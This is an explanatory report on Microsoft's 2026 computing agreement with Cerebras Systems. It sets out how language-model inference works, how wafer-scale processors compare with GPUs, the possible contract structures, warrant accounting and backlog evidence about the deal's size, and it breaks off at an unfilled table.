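# Why Microsoft signed with Cerebras for AI computing in 2026

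## The two companies and how AI models are served

In October 2026 Microsoft signed a cloud computing agreement with Cerebras Systems, a Californian company that makes AI processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. Cerebras announced the agreement with its third-quarter results on 12 November 2026 but did not disclose the financial terms. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, expects revenue from the deal to begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to Wheatley (2026), *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*.

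Cerebras competes mainly on the speed of inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. A company trains a model in a few long stretches, but inference happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question or asks a coding assistant for a change, so its cost grows with use.

### From prompt to answer

Suppose a programmer pastes a long source file into a coding assistant and asks it to fix a bug. Software first splits the text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes, which are often words or parts of words. In this example, the file and question total 10,000 tokens, and the answer will need 500.

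The first stage is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. It can do this because all 10,000 tokens are available from the start. The model's layers consist mostly of weights, which are very large tables of numbers, and the work is mostly multiplication. Once the processor has fetched a block of weights from memory, it can apply that block to thousands of tokens before it needs the next one. Prefill is therefore usually limited by how many multiplications the chip can do per second. The programmer experiences this stage as the pause before the first word appears.

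The next stage is decode, in which the model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the input for the next step. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the steps cannot run in parallel. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes roughly 500 passes through the model. Some services reduce that number by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check them in one pass, but the passes still run one after another. Each pass uses the model's weights again and does little arithmetic per token, so most of the time is spent moving weights from memory to the circuits that multiply them.

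The machine also has to move a second set of data, called the KV cache. In a standard language model, each new token draws on all the tokens before it through a mechanism called attention. The model computes a key and a value for every token, then compares the newest token with the earlier keys to determine how much each earlier value should count. Storing the keys and values in the cache avoids recomputing them at every step. Prefill fills the cache with entries for the prompt's 10,000 tokens, and each step of decode reads the cache and adds one entry.

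The cache can be large. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, one token's entry holds a 128-number key and a 128-number value for each of 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.33 megabytes per token. The programmer's prompt alone would take up about 3.3 gigabytes, and the cache grows with each token of the answer.

### Where the weights are kept

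An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models; Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Most large accelerators keep the model's weights and KV cache in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory chips beside the processor. HBM can hold a lot of data. A rack of 72 AMD GPUs has 31 terabytes of it, or about 430 gigabytes per GPU (Morgan, 2026, *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters*).

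SRAM is memory on the processor. The processor can reach it far more quickly than memory outside the chip, but each bit takes several transistors, so little fits in a given area of silicon. Ordinary accelerators have a modest amount as working memory. Cerebras builds its processor around SRAM, and its second-quarter results list high-bandwidth memory (HBM) among the scarce components it does not use (Cerebras, 2026).

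The difference shows up in memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. During decode for a single user, bandwidth puts a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Cerebras says its processor has 2,625 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's B200 package, a claim that Renaissance Capital (2026) repeated when Cerebras filed to go public. Part of the difference comes from size. Cerebras says its wafer is 58 times larger than a B200 chip, and the B200 package contains two chips, so the wafer is about 29 times larger than the package and has about 90 times the bandwidth per unit of silicon area.

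### One user's speed and the machine's output

In company announcements, "tokens per second" can mean either the speed at which one user's answer appears or throughput, the total number of tokens a machine generates each second for all its users.

Operators usually trade some of each user's speed for throughput by batching, or running many users' requests through the model in the same pass. The hardware has to fetch the weights at every decode step, and a single fetch can serve 32 requests as well as one. But each request has its own KV cache, and the hardware has to read all of the caches at every step, so a larger batch makes each step slower.

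A rough calculation gives the size of the trade. Take an accelerator with 192 gigabytes of HBM and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, close to a B200, running a model like Llama 3 70B with its weights squeezed to one byte each. Every request has 10,000 tokens of context. Counting only the time spent reading memory, the ceilings are these:

| Requests in the batch | Data read per step | Speed for each user | Throughput |
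|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 GB | 109 tokens/s | 109 tokens/s |
| 8 | 96 GB | 83 tokens/s | 665 tokens/s |
| 32 | 175 GB | 46 tokens/s | 1,460 tokens/s |

Processing 32 requests at once instead of one cuts each user's speed by more than half but raises the machine's total output to about thirteen times as much. The machine's purchase price stays the same, so the cost per token drops steeply, which gives an operator with many customers a strong incentive to fill the batch. Memory limits the batch size, since the weights leave 122 gigabytes free, enough for the caches of about 37 such requests.

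This accelerator can't get close to 1,000 tokens per second for one person at any batch size. An operator can raise the maximum speed by spreading the model over many accelerators, which combines their bandwidth, but the chips then lose time exchanging results, and a lot of expensive hardware serves few people.

Cerebras sells computing to fill that gap. In its first-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) reported more than 1,000 tokens per second for Codex-Spark, a coding model it launched with OpenAI. It also cited the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which measured close to the same speed for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. Cerebras reported 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger OpenAI model. These are speeds for a single answer. At 750 tokens per second, the programmer's 500-token fix would take two-thirds of a second to write, compared with eleven seconds at the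 speed in the bottom row of the table.

Other Cerebras figures concern throughput. When Cerebras announced six new data centers in March 2025, it expected them to serve over 40 million tokens per second in total. Forty million tokens per second could serve 40,000 people at 1,000 tokens per second each, or 800,000 people at 50. Cerebras also expects a throughput gain of "up to 5x" from working with the chipmaker AMD on disaggregated inference, running prefill on one kind of accelerator and decode on another. This would mainly let the same wafers serve more people, which may matter to a buyer as much as raw speed because throughput largely determines what a fast token costs.

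### Why capacity comes in megawatts

The biggest contracts for AI computing are usually measured in electrical power. OpenAI, for example, agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing over several years, in a deal that Cerebras valued at more than $20 billion.

A megawatt measures how fast a site can use electricity, and the electricity supply is commonly what limits the site. A data center developer has to secure a grid connection, which can take years, and then install transformers, backup power and cooling to match. Nearly all the power the computers use becomes heat, so a larger supply needs more cooling. A rack of current accelerators can draw more than 100 kilowatts, in which case a megawatt runs fewer than ten racks. Later generations of chips in the same building may generate several times as many tokens from the same supply. A tenant signing a ten-year lease can therefore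 be fairly sure how much power it will have, but can only guess how many tokens that power will generate.

This makes megawatts convenient for planning but poor for comparison. The amount of service a megawatt provides depends on the hardware, model and batch size, so 100 megawatts of Cerebras systems and 100 megawatts of GPUs provide different amounts. Some figures count only the power for the computers, while others include cooling. Totals can also include sites that are not yet running. For example, Cerebras's August 2026 figure of more than 600 megawatts combined live capacity with capacity under contract for delivery by the end of 2027.

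Much of the demand for such sites comes from hyperscalers, which are companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run very large cloud data centers. According to ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026), Microsoft is the third hyperscaler to become a Cerebras customer, after Amazon and Oracle.

### Cerebras and Microsoft

Cerebras was founded in 2016 and is based in Sunnyvale. It makes the wafer-scale engine, a processor made from most of a silicon wafer that other manufacturers would cut into many chips, and builds a complete computer, currently the CS-3, around each one. It sells these systems to organizations that want them on their own premises, and it also runs systems itself and charges for their use as a cloud service. Cloud customers can buy from Cerebras directly or through partners. Cerebras' *Prospectus Summary* already named Microsoft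 Marketplace, Microsoft's online store for other companies' software and services, among those partners, though a listing there does not commit Microsoft to buying anything. Hardware brought in more than half of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, but by the third quarter cloud and other services brought in $141.9 million and hardware $68.9 million, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports.

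Cerebras listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 14 May 2026 at $185 a share. The sale raised $5.5 billion, and the share price rose 68% on the first day, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026). Cerebras put the proceeds at $6.4 billion, including the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. On 12 November, before investors had reacted to the news about Microsoft, the shares closed at $97.75, a little over half the offer price, according to International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026).

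Microsoft needs AI computing both for Azure, the cloud service it sells to other organizations, and for its own products, such as the Copilot assistants. It buys chips, mostly from Nvidia and now in quantity from AMD. In July 2026 Microsoft and AMD announced a large deployment of AMD's "Helios" racks to run frontier models on Azure. They gave no price, but Morgan estimates $5 billion to $10 billion for hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Microsoft also designs its own accelerators, called Maia, and rents capacity from specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which buy accelerators, install them in data centers and charge for their use. A cloud agreement with Cerebras would ordinarily be a rental of this kind, since the supplier owns and runs the machines. But the terms are undisclosed, and the Cerebras systems could instead go in Microsoft's own data centers.

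## What Microsoft agreed to, compared with Cerebras's other large contracts

Cerebras disclosed the agreement in two steps on 12 November 2026. Its results release, as summarized by 24/7 Wall St., mentioned a cloud deal with an unnamed top-three hyperscaler and commercial wins with two others. The unnamed company could have been Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Feldman then confirmed on the earnings call that it was Microsoft, and gave CNBC the same first-quarter date for revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). Cerebras will share details in 2027, according to Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026).

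All of this comes from Cerebras. The news reports of 12 and 13 November quote Feldman but nobody at Microsoft. By contrast, OpenAI and Cerebras issued a joint statement about their contract in January 2026 that gave the amount of computing, the schedule and the purpose, which was faster responses.

Microsoft and Cerebras have not disclosed the contract's price, its length, the amount of computing it covers, or any minimum that Microsoft must pay regardless of use. They also have not said where the systems will be installed, which models they will run, or whether Microsoft wants them for its own products or for resale to Azure customers. The hardware generation is uncertain too. ServerNews reports that Cerebras plans to move from the CS-3 to the CS-4 in the first quarter of 2027, when it also expects its first revenue from Microsoft.

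The share price is a poor guide to the size of the deal. Cerebras shares rose about 17% the next day, a gain that Reuters valued at nearly $4 billion, but it is unclear how much of that came from the Microsoft news because investors learned other things at the same time. Cerebras raised its forecast for 2026 core revenue (the company's own adjusted measure, explained below) from $880–890 million to $940–960 million. It also reported an adjusted profit of $29.8 million, where analysts had expected a loss of $38.4 million.

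### Three forms of contract

Cerebras can host its machines for a fee, sell them outright, or place them in the customer's data centers under a continuing arrangement. The table shows the usual division of ownership, duties and risk, though individual contracts can differ.

| | Capacity that Cerebras hosts | Systems placed in the customer's data centers | Outright sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machines | Cerebras | Either party | Customer |
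| Supplier of building and power | Cerebras, often through a lease | Customer | Customer |
| Operator | Cerebras | Either party, or both | Customer, often with paid support |
| How Cerebras earns | Fees over the life of the contract | Rent, usage fees or a share of sales | Mostly a price on delivery |
| Who pays for idle machines | Customer up to any minimum commitment, Cerebras beyond it | The owner, unless the other party has promised a minimum | Customer |
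| Who pays if machines fail early or become outdated | Cerebras | Usually the owner | Customer, apart from any warranty |

A placed system differs from a sold one in who owns it and whether Cerebras keeps earning from it. The machine, the hall and the power supply can be the same.

The last row shows whether each customer rents or buys, which affects who bears the cost if the machines fail early. Culper Research, an investment firm that has bet against Cerebras's shares, alleges that the wafers fail after about two years of use. If that were true, a customer renting capacity could leave the cost of replacement to Cerebras, while one that had bought its machines would depend on its warranty. Whether or not Culper is right, a cautious customer has a reason to rent an unfamiliar processor before buying it.

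Cerebras has reasons to rent out its machines and reasons to sell them. In the first quarter of 2026, its cloud and services business had a gross margin of 49%, against 41% for hardware, according to The Energy Mag. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product. Renting was therefore more profitable, but it brings in money slowly, and Cerebras has to pay for the machines and the building first. Selling brings in money sooner, and someone else has to provide the building.

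### OpenAI: capacity that Cerebras hosts

OpenAI's contract is the largest example of hosting. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reported that under the January 2026 agreement, the partners will build 750 megawatts of capacity in stages through 2028 and Cerebras will host it. People familiar with the deal valued it at more than $10 billion at the time. By June, Cerebras put it at more than $20 billion. Both figures are lower bounds, so they do not strictly conflict, but the gap is a reason not to rely on early estimates of what such contracts are worth.

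At $20 billion, OpenAI pays about $27 million per megawatt over the life of the contract. If Microsoft paid the same rate, a $1 billion contract would buy about 37 megawatts, one-twentieth of OpenAI's capacity. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because a different contract length or mix of services would change the rate.

In return for that money, Cerebras has to find the buildings. In Alabama, for example, it is leasing 40 megawatts from the developer Digi Power X for an initial ten years at $1.1 billion, according to Oladimeji (2026) in *Cerebras Secures 40MW at Digi Power X Alabama Facility*. The rent is $2.75 million per megawatt per year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI pays per megawatt over its whole contract. The site was still under development when Cerebras signed, with 15 megawatts due in one phase and 25 in the next. Cerebras said on its first-quarter earnings call that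 it also rents capacity from third parties to meet cloud demand while it builds its own data centers (transcribed by MarketBeat, 2026).

A ten-year lease can last longer than the customer contract it was signed to serve. If OpenAI did not renew its contract, Cerebras would still owe the rent and would need another customer for the machines. This is the main risk for a hosting company, and a second large cloud customer such as Microsoft would reduce it.

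OpenAI also carries some risk because it depends on Cerebras to deliver on time, and deliveries have already run late. ServerNews reports that after a delay of more than 90 days, the parties may cancel the affected part of a contract. The customer then avoids paying for the missing capacity but still lacks a replacement. Quartr's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) lists a $1 billion working capital loan from OpenAI to Cerebras. The loan helps Cerebras pay its bills before the service earns anything, and it makes OpenAI a creditor of its supplier.

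### Amazon and Oracle: Cerebras systems inside another cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is installing Cerebras systems in its own data centers to run inference alongside Amazon's Trainium chips. AWS will sell this inference through Bedrock, which gives its customers access to models from many developers. The companies launched their partnership in the first quarter of 2026, and Cerebras expects the Bedrock service to start in the first quarter of 2027, according to StorageNewsletter's *Cerebras Systems* (2026). On its August earnings call, Cerebras said it expected its first revenue from hyperscalers in mid-2027, according to Webull's transcript.

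Quartr describes the Amazon contract as a definitive agreement for "joint deployments", which doesn't specify who owns the machines. Amazon provides the building, the power and a very large number of existing customers, who can buy fast inference without signing up with a new supplier. Cerebras gets a way to sell to those customers. How much it earns may depend on how many Bedrock users will pay extra for speed, which neither company can know before the service opens.

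Oracle announced its agreement in October 2026, the month Microsoft signed. Sacra reports that Oracle will offer Cerebras inference through Oracle Cloud Infrastructure during 2027. Feldman said the hardware would go into Oracle's data centers and the service should open in the summer, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达劲敌”盘后大涨17%！Cerebras业绩大幅超预期 拿下微软订单* (2026). Oracle may well be buying the machines. ServerNews puts Cerebras's third-quarter core hardware revenue at $86 million before any contribution from Oracle, and excluding Oracle from that figure makes sense only if its payments will count as hardware revenue.

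If so, the Oracle contract combines two of the forms in the table, because Cerebras sells hardware to Oracle, which then sells a cloud service to its own customers. A journalist could fairly call it a hardware deal or a cloud deal.

### Warrants for large customers

Amazon's agreement also came with a share warrant, which gives its holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price for a set period. If a customer holds warrants at $100 and the shares reach $150, it gains $50 on each share it buys. Companies often release warrants in steps as the customer buys more, so the warrant works as a volume discount paid in stock. It also gives the customer an interest in the supplier's success, and the customer's own orders may help raise the share price.

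Accounting rules treat the warrant as the discount it is. Cerebras deducts its value from revenue bit by bit, although no cash leaves the company, and Wheatley notes that the adjusted revenue figure leaves this deduction out. The same figure also leaves out pass-through revenue, which Cerebras counts in its official total. The two adjustments pull in opposite directions, and the published numbers allow a rough split for the third quarter:

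| Third quarter of 2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue under standard accounting rules | 210.8 |
| Add back the deduction for customer warrants | + 36.4 |
| Remove pass-through revenue (the remainder) | − 16.3 |
| Core revenue | 230.9 |

Warrants therefore reduced revenue by about 15%. They had a much smaller effect at the start of the year. In the first quarter, official revenue was $2.1 million higher than core revenue because the warrant deduction was smaller than the pass-through revenue. By the third quarter, the deduction was more than twice the pass-through revenue.

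Neither Microsoft nor Cerebras has said whether Microsoft received a warrant. If it did, the contract's headline value would overstate what Cerebras earns from it. A warrant would not establish whether the contract is for hardware or cloud services, though. Official hardware revenue in the third quarter was $17 million below core hardware revenue, so warrants reduced hardware revenue as well as any cloud revenue they applied to.

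### Whether Microsoft is renting or buying

The only description of the contract on record is "cloud deal", which suggests that Microsoft is renting machines rather than buying them. Cerebras reports cloud revenue separately from hardware revenue, so the money will probably appear on the cloud line, as fees for machines that Cerebras owns. Wheatley quotes Feldman as saying that revenue "begins to show up" in the first quarter, which fits a stream of fees better than a single delivery, although it could also fit a series of hardware shipments.

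The timing gives some further support:

| Customer | Agreement | First service or revenue | Location of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2026 | First model in service in February 2026 | Sites that Cerebras provides |
| Amazon | First quarter of 2026 | Service expected in the first quarter of 2027 | Amazon's data centers |
| Oracle | Announced October 2026 | Service expected in summer 2027 | Oracle's data centers |
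| Microsoft | October 2026 | Revenue expected in the first quarter of 2027 | Undisclosed |

OpenAI had a model, Codex-Spark, running on Cerebras hardware within about a month because Cerebras could give it time on systems that were already working. Sacra describes Codex-Spark as the first milestone of the partnership. Amazon and Oracle have to fit unfamiliar machines into their own data centers and connect them to their own software, and they have allowed most of a year or more. Microsoft's interval of three to six months falls between the two, which would be quick for a new service inside Azure but ordinary for rented capacity. The comparison is loose because service dates and revenue dates can differ. Cerebras could book a hardware sale to Microsoft in March even if the machines served no one until the autumn.

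A serious argument on the other side is that Cerebras is short of places to put machines. According to Reuters, Feldman blamed the late OpenAI deliveries on an industry-wide shortage of land and power and said chip manufacturing was not the constraint. Cerebras has secured 700 megawatts for delivery by the end of 2027, less than the 750 it has promised OpenAI by the end of 2028. Any large block of hosted capacity for Microsoft in early 2027 would have to come from the same supply, a problem Microsoft would avoid by putting the machines in its own data centers.

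Because data center space is short, Cerebras is for now growing by selling machines to customers that have somewhere to put them. The company forecasts total core revenue of $310 million to $330 million for the fourth quarter, but ServerNews reports that it expects cloud revenue to stay at about the third-quarter level of $145 million because it lacks space. Hardware would have to bring in about $175 million, roughly double the third quarter's $86 million. Wheatley reports that Feldman told analysts that long waits and higher prices for GPUs create an opening "particularly on the hardware side".

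The word "cloud" does not exclude this. It could refer to Microsoft's type of business or to the Azure service that will use the machines, as it could for Oracle. Cerebras could also keep ownership of systems in Microsoft's data centers and charge for their use, which would be cloud revenue for Cerebras while Microsoft supplied the power.

Microsoft may instead be reselling Cerebras's service, rather than renting or buying in the ordinary sense. Under an arrangement like Bedrock's, Azure could list Cerebras inference, charge customers by the token and pass part of the price to Cerebras. Microsoft might then have promised to spend very little. This would go further than Cerebras's existing listing in Microsoft Marketplace, because Microsoft itself would sell the service, but it would be much weaker evidence of Microsoft's own need for computing than a large rental would be.

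Microsoft is more likely to be renting the machines than buying them, because the wording and the timing both suggest a rental. It is largely unclear where the machines will be located.

### What the backlog can show about size

Several commentators have tried to estimate the size of the deal from Cerebras's backlog, the contracted revenue it has yet to earn. The backlog rose from about $25 billion in August to about $26 billion in the third-quarter results. Wheatley observes that so small a rise does little to settle concerns that the contracts with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft are all fairly small. The reasoning is that signing three of the world's largest cloud providers should have increased the backlog much more.

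The $26.1 billion backlog can't be used to infer the size of Microsoft's contract. That figure is from 30 September 2026, and Microsoft signed in October, so even a contract as large as OpenAI's would not be included.

ServerNews, citing Data Center Dynamics, reports that the figure excludes both Microsoft and Oracle. Microsoft's exclusion is clear from the dates alone, but the evidence for Oracle's is weaker because other coverage of the results, including 24/7 Wall St.'s, gives the total without this qualification. Amazon seems to be excluded too. According to Webull's transcript of the August call, Cerebras said its $25.4 billion backlog on 30 June did not include hyperscalers such as AWS. If Cerebras followed the same practice in September, comparing the figures for the two dates gives no information about Microsoft, Oracle or Amazon.

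The backlog does give some information about the other customers. It falls as Cerebras earns the revenue in it and rises as customers sign new commitments. Between June and September, it rose by $0.7 billion, while Cerebras recognized $0.2 billion of revenue, some or all of it from the backlog. New commitments, minus any cancellations, were therefore between $0.7 billion and $0.9 billion.

OpenAI is a likely source for part of this, because Feldman said it had increased its purchases since the second quarter. According to Wheatley, Feldman also said OpenAI accounted for "a significant portion" of the $26.1 billion total. 东方财富网 attributes the whole amount to OpenAI, but Feldman's description is safer to rely on.

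The backlog for 31 December will be the first that can include Microsoft. Backlog includes only what customers have committed to pay. If Microsoft has promised to take a fixed quantity of computing for several years, the full value should appear. If it pays only for what it or its customers use, most of the expected revenue generally won't appear before Cerebras earns it. That may be why Amazon's contract was missing from the June figure, months after the partnership began. A sharp rise at year-end would be good evidence of a large commitment, but a flat figure could mean either that the deal is small or that it has no guaranteed minimum.

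Cerebras's forecast for 2027 is a slightly better clue, because Feldman gave it in November, after the Microsoft contract was signed. He repeated an earlier expectation that revenue would triple in 2027. Since the company had just raised the midpoint of its 2026 forecast from $885 million to $950 million, tripling now implies revenue of $2.85 billion instead of $2.66 billion. That increase of about $195 million includes the effects of Oracle and every other change in the company's prospects, as well as Microsoft.

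Taken literally, this suggests that Microsoft will add at most a modest amount to the 2027 revenue Cerebras had already planned for. But "triple" is a round number, and Cerebras may have been counting on a hyperscaler contract before signing one. The shortage of data center space also limits how much Cerebras can earn from any customer that year. A contract that starts small in early 2027 and grows considerably once more sites open would also fit the forecast.

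## How a wafer-scale system runs a language model

Whether Microsoft rents or buys Cerebras systems, it gets computers that are each built around one very large processor, which keeps the model in its own memory. This design makes single answers fast but large models expensive to host.

### Making one processor from a wafer

A chip factory makes chips by projecting the same pattern many times onto a silicon wafer. The optics limit each pattern to 858 square millimeters, so an ordinary chip can't be larger than that. The factory leaves narrow strips called scribe lines between the patterns, and a saw later cuts along them to separate the chips.

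Cerebras skips the cutting and runs wires across the scribe lines. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) describes its current processor, the WSE-3, as a grid of 12 by 7 identical patterns in a square about 21.5 centimeters on each side. Each pattern contains thousands of small processing units called cores. Every core has its own SRAM and links to the cores beside it, including those across a scribe line, so the 84 patterns work as a single grid.

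Every wafer has defects. In ordinary production a defect ruins one chip, and for chips near the maximum size, well under half usually work. A processor made from the whole wafer has to work despite its defects, so Cerebras makes the cores very small and prints more than it needs. The WSE-3 has 970,000 cores, of which Cerebras enables 900,000, and the wiring carries data around the bad ones. Wafers from the same production batch are more alike than wafers from different batches, so Cerebras orders a custom set of printing masks for each batch's upper wiring layers. Xie and colleagues report that nearly every wafer ends up usable, though the extra masks add significantly to its cost. Culper's allegation is about wafers that fail later, in use, rather than the manufacturing defects that the spare cores handle.

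The wafer draws about 25 kilowatts. It runs at roughly one volt, so it needs about 25,000 amperes, far too much to bring in from the edges. Cerebras delivers the power at a higher voltage and converts it in 84 modules, one for each pattern, on a circuit board directly behind the wafer. A liquid-cooled copper plate presses against the other face. Silicon and circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm, and across 21 centimeters the difference could crack a conventional package, so the plate is able to slide against the wafer.

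The coolant has to reach the wafer at about 21°C, while Nvidia's comparable racks can use coolant as warm as 45°C. The CS-3 also needs nearly three times as much coolant flow per kilowatt as Nvidia's reference design. If Microsoft wanted CS-3 systems in its own data centers, it would probably have to add chillers and larger pumps to halls designed for GPUs. Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to need close to the usual flow.

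Fast connections out of the wafer are the hardest to add. All 84 patterns have to be identical for the wires to line up, so any high-speed transmitter added to one would have to be added to all of them. Most of the copies would sit in the middle of the wafer, where they couldn't reach the outside and would take space from cores. The WSE-3 has only 150 gigabytes per second of external bandwidth, a sixth of what one Nvidia Blackwell GPU has for links to other GPUs.

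### Specifications of the CS-3 and CS-4

Cerebras (2026) announced the CS-4 on 18 August 2026, with first shipments due that quarter. It puts three wafers in one rack. The figures below come from Cerebras's specifications, as collected in ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026).

| | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | One WSE-3 | Three WSE-3 Turbo |
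| Cores | 900,000 | 2.7 million |
| SRAM | 44 GB | 132 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | About 21 PB/s | 129.6 PB/s |
| External bandwidth | 150 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Delay between wafers | 5 microseconds | As little as 2 microseconds |
| Peak arithmetic (16-bit, sparse) | 125 petaflops | 750 petaflops |
| Power per wafer | 25–27 kW | Undisclosed |

A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes. The 21 petabytes per second is the combined bandwidth of 900,000 separate memories, each of which supplies about 23 gigabytes per second, less than the memory in a typical laptop. The processor reaches that total only when every core reads from its own memory at the same time.

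The arithmetic figure needs a larger correction. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second, and "sparse" means that Cerebras counts multiplications the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. Xie and colleagues calculate that seven in eight of the operations in the quoted 125 petaflops are skippable, which leaves 15.6 petaflops of actual arithmetic. One Nvidia GB300 GPU reaches about 15 petaflops, though with less precise 4-bit numbers. The wafer's main advantage over current GPUs is therefore bandwidth.

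The WSE-3 Turbo is the WSE-3 design running about twice as fast, with the same 44 gigabytes of memory. Cerebras says the CS-4 can supply each wafer with twice as much power, and ServeTheHome infers from this a figure of about 54 kilowatts per wafer. Three wafers would draw around 160 kilowatts.

Cerebras has published little about the CS-5. In Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call* (2026), Feldman scheduled it for the second half of 2027. By November, Cerebras planned to start production around the middle of 2027, according to ServerNews. The CS-5 will use the same rack design as the CS-4, with new modules. If Microsoft's first systems are CS-4s, a successor could arrive within about a year.

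Cerebras may be slow to add more memory. Its first three generations of processors had 18, 40 and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, and Xie and colleagues note that SRAM cells have essentially stopped shrinking in newer manufacturing processes. Cerebras is working on bonding a second wafer of memory to the processor, and on a wafer of optical links to improve external bandwidth, but it has not published a date for either.

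### The ceiling on one user's speed

One user's decode speed can't exceed memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token, because the processor can't finish a token before the last byte arrives. The number of bytes depends on the model's design. Many large models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many alternative blocks of weights and selects a few of them for each token. Memory has to hold all the weights, but decode reads only the selected ones.

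If a model has 35 billion active weights at one byte each, generating each token requires reading 35 gigabytes, not counting the KV cache. A GPU with 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth can therefore produce at most 229 tokens per second for one user. Eight such GPUs, each holding an eighth of every layer, can reach about 1,830, not counting the time they spend exchanging data.

GPUs that share a layer usually must exchange partial results twice per layer. If each exchange takes 5 microseconds, a 60-layer model spends 600 microseconds per token on exchanges, on top of 547 microseconds reading from memory, and the limit falls to about 870 tokens per second. *LIMINAL* (2025), a modeling study of decode performance, finds that such delays become a main limit once memory is about ten times faster than the HBM3 generation.

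For the WSE-3, the same formula gives 21 petabytes per second divided by 35 gigabytes, or 600,000 tokens per second. Independent measurements on models of various sizes range from hundreds to the low thousands of tokens per second.

In theory, arithmetic limits the wafer's speed more tightly than bandwidth does. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses a standard rule that caps a chip's speed at the lower of its peak arithmetic rate and its bandwidth multiplied by the operations it performs on each byte. With one user, each one-byte weight requires one multiplication and one addition, or two operations per byte. The WSE-3 can perform only about 0.74 operations for each byte it can read, so it runs out of arithmetic first. At 70 billion operations per token, 15.6 petaflops allows about 223,000 tokens per second.

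### Spreading a model over many wafers

The 35 gigabytes of active weights would fit on one wafer, but the model may select different experts for the next token, so all the experts have to be in memory. If the model has a trillion weights at one byte each, it takes up 1,000 gigabytes. At 44 gigabytes per wafer, it needs 23 wafers before storing any KV cache. Four GPUs with 288 gigabytes of HBM each could hold the same weights. At four bits per weight, the model would still need 12 wafers.

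Keeping the weights in cheaper memory outside the wafer would avoid this, but the connection is far too slow for decode. Cerebras offered up to 1.2 petabytes of external memory for training when it launched the CS-3 in 2024. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modeling AI hardware, estimates that loading a 360-gigabyte model for each token would take 300 milliseconds, 14 times as long as decode on five Nvidia H100 GPUs. That estimate assumes an external bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second. At the WSE-3's 150 gigabytes per second, each token would take 2.4 seconds.

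Cerebras instead leaves the weights in place and moves the user's data from wafer to wafer, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. The first wafer holds the first group of layers, the second holds the next group, and so on. For each token, the first wafer computes its layers and sends the result, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, to the next wafer. Even a slow connection can carry a list that size quickly. After the last wafer finishes, the software picks the new token and sends it back to the first. Cerebras ran Llama 3 70B this way on four wafers.

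Because the wafers work in turn, extra ones add memory but don't make a single answer faster. One user leaves 22 of the 23 wafers idle at any moment, while 23 users can keep them all busy, with each wafer working on a different user's token. Total output is then 23 times as high, and nobody's answer slows down much. Adding users to a batch on GPUs usually slows each user's answer somewhat, but a Cerebras operator can fill the idle wafers first.

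### What limits the speed in practice

Layers on the same wafer also run one at a time for each token, because each layer takes the previous layer's result as input. Only the cores that hold the current layer can work on a single user's token. If the trillion-weight model has 60 layers on 23 wafers, each layer occupies a little over a third of a wafer, which lowers the arithmetic limit to about 85,000 tokens per second.

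Communication lowers it much further. *WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes custom inference software for the older WSE-2 and measures where the time went. The team included researchers at Microsoft Research, so people at Microsoft had studied the hardware well before the contract, but this is not evidence of why the company signed.

The delay comes from how the cores divide a multiplication. Each core multiplies the weights in its own memory by its part of the input. The partial results must then cross the grid and be added together before the next step can begin. A message moves one core per clock cycle, so crossing a row of 420 cores takes about 0.4 microseconds, and each layer requires several rounds of sending and adding.

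He and colleagues reached 2,700 tokens per second on Llama 3 8B, a small model with 32 layers. That is 370 microseconds per token, or about 12 microseconds per layer. Reading a layer's weights at the wafer's full bandwidth would take only about 0.02 microseconds. When the researchers enlarged the grid from 420 by 420 cores to 660 by 660, decode slowed to about 2,240 tokens per second. If bandwidth had been the limit, decode would have sped up, because the larger grid had more memory working in parallel.

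They also found that the system lost performance because the cores couldn't fully overlap memory access with arithmetic and those at the edges did too little work. Each core had only 48 kilobytes of memory, so the software had to divide the model into successive stages on the wafer, which cut its use of the chip to about a fifth. Newer hardware and Cerebras's own software may do better.

Splitting a model over several wafers also adds delay from the links between them. With 23 wafers and 5 microseconds per link, the delay is 115 microseconds per token. The table compares these limits with a measured speed for Kimi K2.6, which also has about a trillion weights.

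| Limit considered | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|
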